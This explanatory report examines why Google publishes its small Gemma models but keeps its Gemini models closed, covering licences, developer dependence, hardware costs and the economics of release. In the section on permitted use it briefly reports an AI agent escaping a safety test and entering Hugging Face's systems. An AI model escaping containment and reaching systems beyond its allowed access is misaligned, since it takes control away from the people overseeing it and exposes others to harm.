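# Google's closed models, open weights from rival labs, and developer dependence

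## What does releasing a model's weights mean, and what does a developer without them depend on?

Google trains two families of general-purpose AI model. Anyone can download the smaller models, Gemma, and run them on their own machines. The strongest models, Gemini, stay on Google's servers, and outsiders use them through an app or a paid interface. Other labs (organisations that train AI models) also choose whether to release their best models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs private, while the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish theirs. The choice matters to developers, the people and firms that build products or research on a model someone else trained. A developer who builds on Gemini relies on Google to keep serving it at a price and on terms the developer can accept. A developer who builds on a published model partly escapes that reliance.

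### What the weights are

A modern AI model is a layered network of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that the first stage of training, which uses the most computing, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Labs then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to suit a task or change its behaviour, using much less computing.

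To run a trained model, a computer loads the weights into memory, passes the user's text through the layers and produces a reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, leaving the weights unchanged. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture, which describes how the units connect, therefore has what the expensive training stage produced and doesn't need to repeat it. A product like ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters, and a lab that publishes weights doesn't have to publish those other parts.

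### The range of access

Labs can give outsiders different degrees of access to their models. The table follows a scale in Bengio and colleagues' report. The more recent examples at the open end come from *Open Language Models*, Lambert's 2026 guest lecture at Harvard.

| Access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully private | Nothing | An experimental OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard on olympiad mathematics in 2025 |
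| App only | Use the model inside the lab's own application | Midjourney v7, an image generator |
| API | Send requests from their own software | Anthropic's Claude |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the lab's servers | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI |
| Fully open | Also study the training data and code, and repeat the training | Olmo 3, from the US non-profit Ai2 |

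A developer's software uses an API, or application programming interface, to send requests to a model on someone else's servers. Models in the first four rows are closed because the weights stay with the lab and its hosting partners. A rival can train its own model on the answers it gets through an API, a technique known as distillation, but this produces an imitation and doesn't give the rival the original weights.

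People often call the fifth row "open source", but that overstates how open it is. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody outside the lab can rebuild the model without the training code and data. Google's Gemma 3 is typical. The European Open Source AI Index's *Gemma* entry records published weights but no training code or details of the pre-training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Developers can run a model without the recipe, but its absence hampers researchers who want to know where a behaviour came from.

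### What a licence adds or takes away

A lab can publish a model's weights, data and code and still restrict how people use them, as the research collaboration BigScience did with BLOOM. The restrictions are set out in the licence, the contract that comes with the files. Lambert summarises permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT as letting anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute the model as long as they keep the notice attached. Alibaba releases Qwen models under Apache 2.0, OpenAI does the same with gpt-oss, and Google later did so with Gemma 4.

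Custom licences restrict some of that freedom. Lambert finds that their terms can include revenue thresholds, branding requirements and lists of forbidden uses, and he does not count them as open-source licences. Kimi K3's licence has a revenue threshold, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A company that sells access to models as a service, and whose group revenue passes $20 million in twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The clause applies to hosts, the companies that run models for others, so it also affects small developers who would never reach the threshold themselves but rent the model from a company that does.

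It is unclear how binding these terms are. Lambert notes that much of this is untested in court, and Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models even though the licence explicitly prohibited it. A custom licence probably constrains a listed company with a legal department far more than it does an anonymous person with a copy of the files.

### Why publication runs one way

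Once people have downloaded the weights, the lab cannot get them back. Hugging Face, the main site where labs post models, can take a page down, and Bengio and colleagues regard that as a significant barrier to casual misuse. But anyone who stored or re-posted a copy can keep using it. A lab can fix a flaw in a closed model for every user by changing the copy on its servers, but with an open model it can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it. Users can also fine-tune away the refusals that the lab trained in, and the lab will not see them do it.

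A lab can publish a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but it can't take them back afterwards. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French lab published that model's weights in October 2026 after three weeks of extra training. A lab can also open a model to progressively larger groups and look for faults at each stage. This is a reason for caution when a lab is unsure what its model can do, but not a decisive one, because outside developers and researchers go without the weights in the meantime, and someone could steal them anyway. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though they doubted that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

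### Five kinds of dependence

Developer dependence is how much a developer loses if one provider raises its prices, or changes, restricts or withdraws a model. The developer can limit most such losses by leaving, but switching takes money and time and sacrifices some quality. Labs try to make switching to their models easier. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, for example, advertises an API compatible with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. But the card also requires developers to send K3's earlier reasoning back to it in a long conversation, along with its earlier answers, which could cause problems for software written for another model. Dependence has five parts, and holding the weights helps more with some than with others.

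Open weights make a developer less dependent on one seller's prices, because it can run the model on its own hardware or choose among hosts. But competition may lower prices less than one would expect. When Moonshot published K3's weights in July 2026, Willison counted seven providers already selling the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. Developers would have found little immediate discount, though prices that early are weak evidence of where the market will settle.

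Weights help most with **continued availability**. Shivam notes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that an organisation can keep running an open model after the lab withdraws it or changes its commercial terms. A developer with a copy and the machines to run it no longer depends on the lab for access to that model. The developer can also keep using it if a government interrupts the lab's service, as happened briefly to two Anthropic models in 2026 under a US export-control directive. A developer who rents the model from a host has less protection, because the host may drop it and the developer must then find another host. Having a model's weights also gives a developer no right to the lab's later models.

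Developers who store a model's weights themselves avoid the risk that a provider will change the model while their product depends on it. To keep the model's behaviour stable, they also have to keep the same software for running it and the same numerical precision for the weights, since compressing the weights can lower the quality of the output. Developers who use a hosting company have to trust it to keep both the same. Those who freeze a model also keep whatever weaknesses it was released with and have to install any fix by hand.

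**Permitted use.** The provider of a closed model can refuse a request or close an account. A developer running the weights on its own machine avoids both risks, though the licence and the law still apply. Shivam describes a case from July 2026, when an AI agent built on OpenAI's models escaped a safety test and entered Hugging Face's systems. According to Nvidia, closed AI services then blocked parts of the investigation because they could not distinguish the investigators from the attackers. Hugging Face reportedly turned to an open model, GLM-5.2, and ran it on its own infrastructure to analyse more than 17,000 actions. Nvidia was campaigning for open models at the time, so it is not a neutral source, but the problem it describes is what one would expect when a filter has no information about who sent a request.

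With open weights, a developer's control of its data depends on where the model runs. If the developer runs it on its own machines, confidential records never leave them, and the developer doesn't depend on another company to protect them. If it uses a host, the records go to the host, so it still depends on another company, although a wider choice of hosts may let it pick one it trusts more.

### What it takes to run a model

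Several of these gains go only to developers who can run the model themselves, and the first obstacle is fitting the weights into the memory of the graphics cards or similar chips that do the calculation. The size of the weights in bytes is the number of weights, or parameters, multiplied by the bits each one takes up and divided by eight.

Take the largest Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters. At the standard 16 bits each, the weights need about 62 GB. Compression to 4 bits each brings this down to about 15.5 GB, usually at some cost in quality. Google gives 69.9 GB and 17.5 GB in its own guidance, because it adds 20% for other things that must be loaded. (Twenty per cent on top of 62 would be 74. Google appears to count in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger.)

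The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and longer text needs more. In *Gemma 4 31B and 26B A4B*, kaitchup estimates that the uncompressed model needs a 96 GB card to handle the longest input it accepts. Using 4-bit weights reduces the total to between 37 and 40 GB, and compressing the working memory as well could make it fit on a 32 GB card. A developer without one large card can split the model across smaller ones, and vLLM, a program for serving models, provides a sample command that splits it across two. A small firm or a determined hobbyist can manage any of these setups.

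Kimi K3 is about ninety times larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the weights alone take up about 1.4 TB. A common type of data-centre card holds 80 GB, so storing the weights takes at least 18 cards, before any working memory. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any given token, which greatly reduces the calculation needed. All the parameters still have to stay loaded, because the next token may use a different set.

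In practice 18 cards are not enough. Hyperstack, a cloud company, reports in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) that the downloaded model takes up 1.56 TB on disk, because the 4-bit format also stores scaling factors and the model has other components. That raises the minimum to 20 cards. Hyperstack's method also splits every layer evenly across the cards, and between 16 and 32 cards, K3's dimensions allow only those two numbers. The company therefore used 32 cards, in four machines, at $64 an hour. Newer cards are expensive, but fewer are needed. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026) guidance recommends at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 cards, and its configuration for the older H200 uses two machines with eight cards each.

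A cluster rented at $64 an hour costs about $46,000 if it runs all month. Ignoring input charges, Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens, so the cluster has to produce more than four million tokens of output an hour to be cheaper. The $64 rate is for spare capacity, which the cloud company can take back when it needs the machines, so a developer who rents on those terms can still lose access to the model. Changing the model is harder still. Google warns that fine-tuning even a Gemma model takes drastically more memory than running it.

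A firm that accepts K3's licence but owns no cluster to run the model on will buy access by the token from a host, much as it would for a closed model. With open weights, it mainly gains a choice of sellers.

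## Which models has Google released, and which has it kept closed?

Google has published the weights of many models. It has been reluctant only with its strongest general-purpose language models, which it has kept closed since about 2021. The open language models it has released alongside them since February 2024 are small.

### Before Gemma

By the spring of 2024 Google had already released many open models. Hugging Face's *Gemma release* page lists BERT, ALBERT, ELECTRA, T5, mT5, Flan-T5 and Switch Transformers alongside the new Gemma files. BERT, from 2018, learned to fill in missing words and was mostly useful for sorting and searching text. T5, from 2019, handled every language task, including translation and summarising, by turning one text into another. Many researchers outside Google built on both. The largest Switch Transformer, a research model from 2021, has 1.6 trillion parameters,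 about fifty times as many as any Gemma. It uses only a small fraction of them for each token, so its size is a poor guide to how it would compare with a modern chatbot.

Google announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in 2021 and PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, in 2022. It published papers about both but did not release the weights. It continued to release smaller models, though. Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, came out some months after PaLM, so Google did not change from an open lab to a closed one on a single date.

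### Gemini and Gemma

Google announced the first Gemini models, all closed, in December 2023. Gemma followed on 21 February 2024, in two sizes (Google, *Gemma releases*, 2024). The last column of the table gives the strongest Gemini model available to developers or subscribers when each Gemma generation came out.

| Generation | Date | Sizes, in parameters | Licence | Strongest Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
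| Gemma | February 2024 | 2B, 7B | Gemma terms | 1.0 Ultra |
| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | 2B, 9B, 27B | Gemma terms | 1.5 Pro |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B; 270M added later | Gemma terms | 2.0 Pro (experimental) |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | E2B, E4B, 26B-A4B, 31B; 12B added in June | Apache 2.0 | 3.1 Pro |

Google announced Gemma 2 in May 2024 and made it available to download in June, so sources date it differently. 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemma 3 as 'world's best single-accelerator model'* (2025) gives May, while Wikipedia's *Gemma (language model)* gives June.

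In the Gemma 4 row, the E in E2B stands for "effective". According to VentureBeat, the model has 5.1 billion parameters, but more than half of them are in lookup tables that take up storage and need very little calculation, so it runs about as fast as a model with 2.3 billion. The 26B-A4B is a mixture of experts, meaning its layers contain many small sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them. It has 128 of these experts and uses eight per token, plus one that is always on, so 3.8 billion of its roughly 26 billion parameters are active for each token.

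The largest Gemma grew only from 27 billion parameters in June 2024 to 31 billion in April 2026, but it became much more capable. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* reports that the largest Gemma 4 model scored 89.2% on a 2026 set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, up from 20.8% for the largest Gemma 3. On a test of using software tools to serve retail customers, the score rose from 6.6% to 86.4%. Part of the improvement comes from a "thinking" mode, which Gemma 3 lacked, that lets Gemma 4 work through a problem before it answers. Even so, Google is willing to release far more capable open models in 2026 than it did in 2024. VentureBeat remarks that such scores would have put a closed model at the frontier not long before. Google seems to keep its best current models closed and to release more capable open ones as its best improve.

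Google sells small, cheap Gemini models such as Flash-Lite without releasing their weights, so capability alone doesn't determine which models it keeps closed. Its open models belong to a separate family, Gemma. Google's *Gemma 4* launch post describes them as a complement to Gemini and says they come from the research and technology behind Gemini 3.

### From the Gemma terms to Apache 2.0

For its first two years, Gemma came with a custom licence. In Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), Anne Bertucio and Helen King explained why the company used the term "open models" instead of "open source". Anyone could use Gemma commercially, redistribute it and publish modified versions, but they had to agree to avoid a list of harmful uses, so the licence was not open source. Bertucio and King presented this condition as part of Google's commitment to developing AI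 responsibly, and argued that existing open-source concepts don't always apply to AI systems.

Besides banning some uses, Gemma's terms required anyone who redistributed the model to bind the next user to the same restrictions. According to VentureBeat, Google could also update the terms at will, and the legal review this required drove many companies to Mistral's models or Alibaba's Qwen. The original terms also required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma. That clause is awkward for a developer who wants open weights because a stored copy never changes. "Reasonable efforts" is a flexible standard, but a cautious legal department would still have to ask whether keeping an old version was a breach. Google loosened the terms within a couple of months, as The Decoder's *Google updates and expands its open source Gemma AI model family* reported when the programming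 model CodeGemma came out.

Google replaced its custom terms with Apache 2.0 when it released Gemma 4 in April 2026. Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses and no duty to update, and its copyright grant is irrevocable, so Google can't change the terms for people who already have a copy and comply with the licence. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) lists Gemma 3 as still under the old terms, so a firm with a product built on a fine-tuned Gemma 3 would have to move to Gemma 4 to benefit. In its launch post, Google said it had listened to feedback and wanted to empower developers "without restrictive barriers". That is hard to reconcile with its 2024 position that the restrictions were part of responsible release, unless Google had concluded that they weren't preventing much.

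Even when a model's terms are permissive, Google controls the copies on its own services. In November 2025 it removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after Gemma produced a false claim about the US senator Marsha Blackburn and she called the claim defamatory. Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that developers could still use Gemma through the API. Google said it had never intended consumers to use Gemma for factual questions. Anyone who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

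Google also replaced the Gemma 4 files in July 2026 without changing the model's name. According to The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs*, the update fixed faults in how the model calls outside tools and stopped it from cutting some answers short. The 31B model's score on a telecoms customer-service test rose by 10.1 points to 62.7%. Users reasonably objected that Google should have called it Gemma 4.1, because a developer who downloads "Gemma 4" again on a new server may get a different model from the one they already use, and a researcher who reports a result for "Gemma 4" needs to say which version of the files they used.

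### How Gemma 4 compared with open rivals

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, claims that Gemma 4 rivals larger open models on human-rated tasks. Rankings on Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question, support this. At launch, the 31B model ranked third among open models for text and the 26B model sixth. Kundu, in *Google's Gemma 4 AI can run on smartphones, no Internet required*, names the two models ahead of the 31B as GLM-5 and Kimi 2.5, which are both far larger.

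The Arena scores work like chess ratings, so a gap between two models translates into an expected share of votes. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page lists 1451 for the 31B model, 1416 for the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, 1404 for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and 1354 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. By the standard formula, Gemma's 47-point lead over the smaller Qwen means that voters would prefer its answer about 57% of the time, and its 97-point lead over gpt-oss-120b raises that to about 64%. These are real advantages, but a user who compared only a few answers might not notice the one over the smaller Qwen.

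Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one index, put the models in a different order on 6 April 2026:

| Model | Index score | Output tokens used to run the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 39 million |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 42 | 98 million |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42 | 56 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42 | 61 million |
| GLM-4.7 | 42 | 167 million |

Here Gemma trails a slightly smaller Qwen model. Artificial Analysis traces the deficit mainly to agentic tasks, which require a series of actions to reach a goal. The two models tie at 86% on graduate-level science questions, and Gemma leads on a test of scientific programming. Arena voters judge single answers, so they would mostly miss a weakness on long tasks, which probably explains much of the disagreement between the two rankings. The index is more relevant to a developer building an agent. A developer building a chat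 assistant on a tight budget might still choose Gemma because it needed about 40% as many tokens as Qwen, which reduces expense or waiting time.

The smaller mixture-of-experts model did less well, scoring 31 on the index. A Qwen3.5 model with a similar number of active parameters scored 37, and GLM-4.7-Flash scored 30.

Gemma 4 was therefore a strong open model for its size in April 2026. Artificial Analysis placed it among the best American open-weight models, but it was not the best overall. The models level with it or just ahead on the index all came from Chinese labs. These rankings are also out of date, since Moonshot published the far larger Kimi K3 three months later.

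### A billion downloads

Google counted over 100 million Gemma downloads in the year to March 2025 and over 400 million in total by the launch of Gemma 4. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) announced on 20 August 2026 that the total had passed one billion. Taken at face value, these figures imply about 600 million downloads in the 140 days between the launch and the announcement. That is more than four million a day, compared with an average of under 800,000 a day over the previous thirteen months.

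Download totals are an unreliable measure of how many people use Gemma, though Gemma 4 and its new licence may have been very popular. One user can account for thousands of downloads. A company that starts new servers whenever traffic rises may download the model again for each one, and an automated test may download it every night. The total includes small and specialised models as well as the 31B one. It leaves out people who use Gemma through a host, where a single download may serve a very large number of customers. Google's other figure, of more than 100,000 published variants by April 2026, is somewhat better evidence of use, since someone had to modify the model and post the result, but it doesn't show how many variants anyone relies on. The counts show that Gemma circulates widely, but not how many products would suffer if Google stopped making it.

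### The 124-billion-parameter model

Users of open models complain specifically that Google built a larger Gemma 4 and held it back. When Gemma 4 came out, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, reportedly mentioned a 124-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in a post on X. cgs019283 pointed out the post on Reddit in *Will Gemma 4 124B MoE open as well?*, then added that Dean seemed to have deleted the mention. A Hugging Face user demanded the weights and linked to an archived copy of Dean's post.

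Dean probably did write something of the kind, given two separate accounts and the archive link. The reason the mention disappeared is unknown. The Hugging Face user claims that Google's publicity staff called the number a typo, but gives no source. The same user argues that the experts in the published 26B model are so small that it must be a cut-down copy of a model with about 124 billion parameters. This is weak evidence, because VentureBeat describes the many small experts as a deliberate design choice that makes the model cheaper to run. Cgs019283 wonders whether the model beat Gemini 3 Flash-Lite, which would have given Google a commercial reason to withhold it. That is speculation, as is any other explanation, such as that Google found the model disappointing or never finished it.

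A model of that size would have been in keeping with the rest of the family. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would need 62 GB, the same as the 31B model at 16 bits, so they would fit on the single 80 GB card that Google recommends for the 31B. OpenAI and Alibaba had already published models of about 120 billion parameters. VentureBeat reported at launch that Google had hinted at more sizes. The next one released was smaller, and *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presented it in June as a model for laptops. In July, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gave the range as E2B to 31B.

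The public evidence doesn't establish that Google finished a competitive 124B model and then dropped it to protect a paid product. If it did, that would be the clearest case in its record of reluctance to release a model.

### Gemini 4

Google has also restricted early access to its newest closed models. On 30 September 2026 it announced Gemini 4 Argon and gave it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, with early access for the US government. According to an AFP report in The Standard, the aim was to keep hackers from misusing the model, and Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach". The experts got access through Google's Fairwind programme. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* explains that Fairwind vets organisations, admits only approved teams and forbids them to share or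 resell access.

The restriction lasted about two weeks. In mid-October Google opened Argon to developers through the paid API and to subscribers in the Gemini app. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that free users still had no access. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* gives the API price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with both rates doubling after 30 November.

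Google repeated the pattern with its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026) reports that Carbon went first to selected security defenders on 28 October while Google continued to test its safeguards. Gemini 4 Neon followed in November, and Google offered it to API customers and paying subscribers on the first day, according to the company's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. Only a cybersecurity version was to be released through Fairwind.

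Google was cautious about access to Gemini 4 only briefly, but it kept the weights closed throughout. Developers who waited two weeks for Argon got an API, which left them dependent on Google. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* describes Neon, which costs $3 and $15 per million tokens, as the replacement for Argon, which had first appeared only about seven weeks earlier.

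Google released four Gemini 4 models in those seven weeks. Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models* (2026) site still led with Gemma 4 in late November, and the newer open models were specialised. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), from October, describes a model that turns text and other media into lists of numbers that software can compare, which is useful for search. Razzaq (2026), in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*, reports a model Google built on Gemma 4 to predict how cells react to drugs. Eight months without a new generation is not unusual for Gemma, since thirteen passed between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. But in December 2026, Google's largest general-purpose model with downloadable weights was still the 31B model from April.

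## What does Google gain by keeping its strongest models in-house?

Google has explained in some detail why it publishes Gemma, but has said much less about why it keeps Gemini's weights private. The reasons it gives for caution are mostly about safety. The commercial reasons are easy to infer, but Google has not stated most of them.

### What Google has said

Google's fullest statement on releasing model weights is its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024). The company sent it to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, five weeks after the first Gemma release, as part of a consultation on powerful models with publicly available weights. Google said it released AI systems only when the benefits significantly outweighed the risks. It held open models to a higher standard than closed ones because it could not reverse a release and had fewer ways to limit harm afterwards. It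 wanted a very high safety threshold for releasing the weights of "frontier" models, the most capable ones. Google said it was being cautious because it expected rapid progress over the next few years, and did not claim that existing models were inherently dangerous.

Google argued that open models such as Gemma let people experiment and build applications cheaply, including in emerging markets. It chose two sizes for Gemma that would run on a laptop or desktop, and within weeks outside developers had adapted the model to 15 Indian languages. Google also expected open models to help safety researchers, and user feedback to guide its later open releases.

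The agency also asked about business issues, and Google came closest to giving a commercial reason in its answer, though it did not mention losing sales. It warned that openness could leak intellectual property, that a company gives up much of its control over misuse once it shares a model, and that misuse could damage the company's reputation. On intellectual property, it noted that people can extract training data from open models, but conceded that closed ones are also vulnerable.

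Google also suggested how a frontier model might become open. A lab considering publication could first offer the model through a controlled channel such as an API "for an extended period of time without major safety incidents". Google gave Gemini 1.0 Ultra as an example of a model available through an API, and has since replaced it several times without publishing the weights. The submission did not commit Google to publishing them, but if safety were the only obstacle, the oldest Gemini models would be obvious candidates. Gemma 4 probably outperforms them already. At the end of the consultation, NTIA (2024) favoured openness, with active monitoring of the risks from powerful models, so the outcome did not put pressure on Google to hold back.

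Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has made a similar case in interviews. He told Axios (2025) that Google was a "huge proponent of open science and open source", then asked how anyone could stop bad actors from repurposing the technology. He has also suggested that labs might open only models about a year behind the frontier, which is roughly what Google does with Gemma.

In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a letter, signed by 25 companies, defending open-weight models. Google was not among them (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Within three days Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had endorsed the campaign, which opposed possible US restrictions on downloadable models, according to Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026). Webull reported that Hassabis stressed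 responsible standards for both open and proprietary systems. Pichai's endorsement is compatible with keeping Gemini closed, since a ban on publishing weights could stop Google from releasing new Gemma models and would take away its option of opening Gemini later.

### How a closed model pays

The most obvious gain is revenue from selling access. Google's model APIs handled about 22 billion tokens a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, according to Pichai's remarks for Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"* (2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue rose 82% in a year to $24.8 billion. That figure includes ordinary computing and storage, so it doesn't show how much Gemini earns, but access to models is clearly a large and growing business.

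While Google keeps Gemini's weights private, only Google and its partners can sell the model, so Google can charge well above the cost of running it. The difference helps pay for training. If Google published the weights, any company with enough machines could offer the same model without paying to train it, and competition would push the price towards the running cost. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two papers which found that open models cost 70–90% less to use than equally capable closed ones. Gemini's price might not fall that far, because customers also pay for reliability and support.

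Keeping the weights private also protects Google's techniques. Someone with the weights and the architecture can see how many layers the model has, how its experts are arranged and how it handles long inputs, and can test which parts do what. A skilled team at another lab could learn a good deal this way, even without the training data or recipe.

Keeping the weights private gives weaker protection against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. According to The National's *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open AI models* (2026), American labs have accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of copying their technology this way, and experts say distillation has little to do with whether a model is open. An API already supplies the answers a rival needs, though its provider can limit requests and close accounts that seem to be harvesting answers.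 A rival with the weights could produce as many answers as its machines allowed. It could also read the probability the model gave to every possible next token, which is much more informative than the chosen token alone. Staying closed therefore makes copying Google's models slower and more expensive, but can't prevent it.

A lab that runs its own model can learn which requests fail, which features attract customers and what kinds of misuse people attempt, as far as its contracts and privacy rules allow. When someone runs Gemma on a laptop, Google normally learns nothing unless the user reports back or publishes something.

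Google's submission presents the ability to filter a model's outputs and patch it centrally as a matter of safety. That ability also has commercial value, because Google loses customers and political goodwill when a model embarrasses it. Twenty months after Google warned the agency about reputational harm, it had to take Gemma off AI Studio over the false claim about Senator Blackburn.

Finally, keeping a model in-house lets Google decide later whether to publish it. As an invented example, suppose that publishing has an even chance of gaining Google $100 million or losing it $60 million, and that Google will know which in a year. Publishing today is worth $20 million on average. Waiting is worth $50 million on average, because Google would publish only if it would gain. Google should therefore wait, even though publishing today would make money on average. In practice, waiting is worth somewhat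 less than $50 million because Google would also miss a year of benefits.

### What Google could gain from openness

Google owns several businesses that might earn more if a strong Gemini were free. Economists call such products complements, because they sell better when the product they go with is cheap. The best example is cloud computing. Few firms own the machines to run a flagship model, so many of those wanting to use the published weights would rent machines, some from Google. But Amazon and Microsoft could rent out machines for the same model, so Google would get only part of that business.

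Google also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. A popular free model that ran especially well on them would give developers a reason to choose Google's cloud over one that offers only Nvidia's chips. Google used BERT this way when it published the model in 2018, advertising that anyone could train a question-answering system with it in about 30 minutes on a single Cloud TPU.

Android is a more ambitious precedent. Google told the agency that its free operating system ran on 24,000 models of phone and laptop, and that its free Chromium code powered competing browsers from Microsoft, Amazon and others. Google earns money when people use those devices to search, watch adverts and buy apps. Small Gemma models that run on a phone could help Android in a similar way, since app developers could add AI features without paying for each request. But Android is a poor guide to what Google should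 do with Gemini, because Google already sells access to Gemini, whereas it had no established business selling Android licences when it gave the system away.

Google could also use openness against its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on selling access to their models. Google's services division, which includes search and advertising, brought in $94.5 billion of the company's $119.8 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If Google published a model as good as its competitors' best, their prices would probably fall, and Google could survive a price war more easily. But it would also give a strong model to every company that wants to build a rival to Google Search.

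In a memo that leaked in 2023, a Google engineer claimed that the company had no lasting competitive advantage in AI because open models running on ordinary hardware were catching up. Hassabis confirmed that the memo was real but disagreed with it, according to techyes' *Demis hassabis google deepmind ai alphafold risks*, which appears to be an unlabelled copy of a published interview. If the engineer was right, Google would lose less by opening Gemini, because customers would soon leave anyway.

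### Weighing the gains and losses

The decision can be written as an inequality. Let C be the added profit on complements and S the strategic gain, such as weaker pricing power for competitors, minus whatever they learn from the weights. Let M be the profit margin on the sales that a release would displace, and W the value of being able to wait. Releasing a model pays when

C + S > M + W

The figures below are invented to show how the sum works. They aren't estimates of Google's finances.

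| Invented figures, in $ million | Small model | Flagship | Flagship after a rival's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added profit on complements (C) | 30 | 800 | 400 |
| Strategic gain (S) | 20 | 500 | 500 |
| Margin on displaced sales (M) | 20 | 2,000 | 250 |
| Value of waiting (W) | 10 | 400 | 200 |
| C + S against M + W | 50 > 30 | 1,300 < 2,400 | 900 > 450 |
| Does release pay? | Yes | No | Yes |

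Suppose the small model would earn $40 million in profit if Google sold it only through an API, and publishing it would displace half of those sales. Google would lose $20 million but gain $50 million from complementary products and strategic benefits. Many people who download a small model want to run it on a phone or on private records they can't send to Google, so they would never have been API customers.

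The flagship would earn $5 billion in profit on $10 billion of sales. Publishing it would displace 40% of those sales and cost Google $2 billion in profit. Google would gain much more on complements than it would with the small model, but the gain doesn't rise as fast as the loss, because other cloud companies would take much of the hosting business. With the other figures unchanged, release would pay only if it displaced less than 18% of sales. Even that threshold is generous, because the example assumes that Google could keep charging its remaining customers the old price. A 10% price cut on the remaining $6 billion of sales would cost another $600 million.

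A shortage of computing capacity reduces both M and C. Pichai told investors that Google remained "supply constrained", meaning it could not meet all the demand for its models. If a customer leaves while others are waiting, Google can sell the same capacity to someone else, so it loses less than the full margin on the displaced sale. Google would also have few spare machines to rent to people who wanted to run the published weights.

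In the last column, a rival has published a model as good as Google's flagship. Suppose 35% of Google's sales go to the rival's model whatever Google does. That costs Google $1.75 billion, which it can't recover by keeping Gemini closed. Publishing Gemini would now displace only another 5% of the original sales, or $250 million of profit. The added profit on complements also falls, because Google can already rent out machines to run the rival's model. Waiting is worth less too, partly because people can already get a model that strong even if Google withholds Gemini. In this example, Google would now be better off publishing Gemini.

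The answer depends heavily on how much demand remains for a second free model. If the rival's weights already satisfy most developers, releasing Google's might add only $150 million in profit on complements and $100 million in strategic gain. That total of $250 million is less than $450 million, so Google should keep its model closed. A rival's release makes it cheaper for Google to follow, but it can also leave Google little to gain by following. It is cheaper only if the rival's model is a real substitute. If that model is slightly worse, customers who need the best one will keep paying for Gemini, and M will stay high.

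It is harder to explain why Google keeps superseded Gemini models closed. Google replaced Argon about seven weeks after announcing it, and once customers have moved to a newer model, releasing the old one would displace few sales. If lost sales were the main obstacle, Google would publish its retired models, but it hasn't. The old weights might reveal techniques that Google still uses, or too few people might want an obsolete model to justify the testing and support. Google has not said whether either explanation is correct.

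### An economic model of the choice

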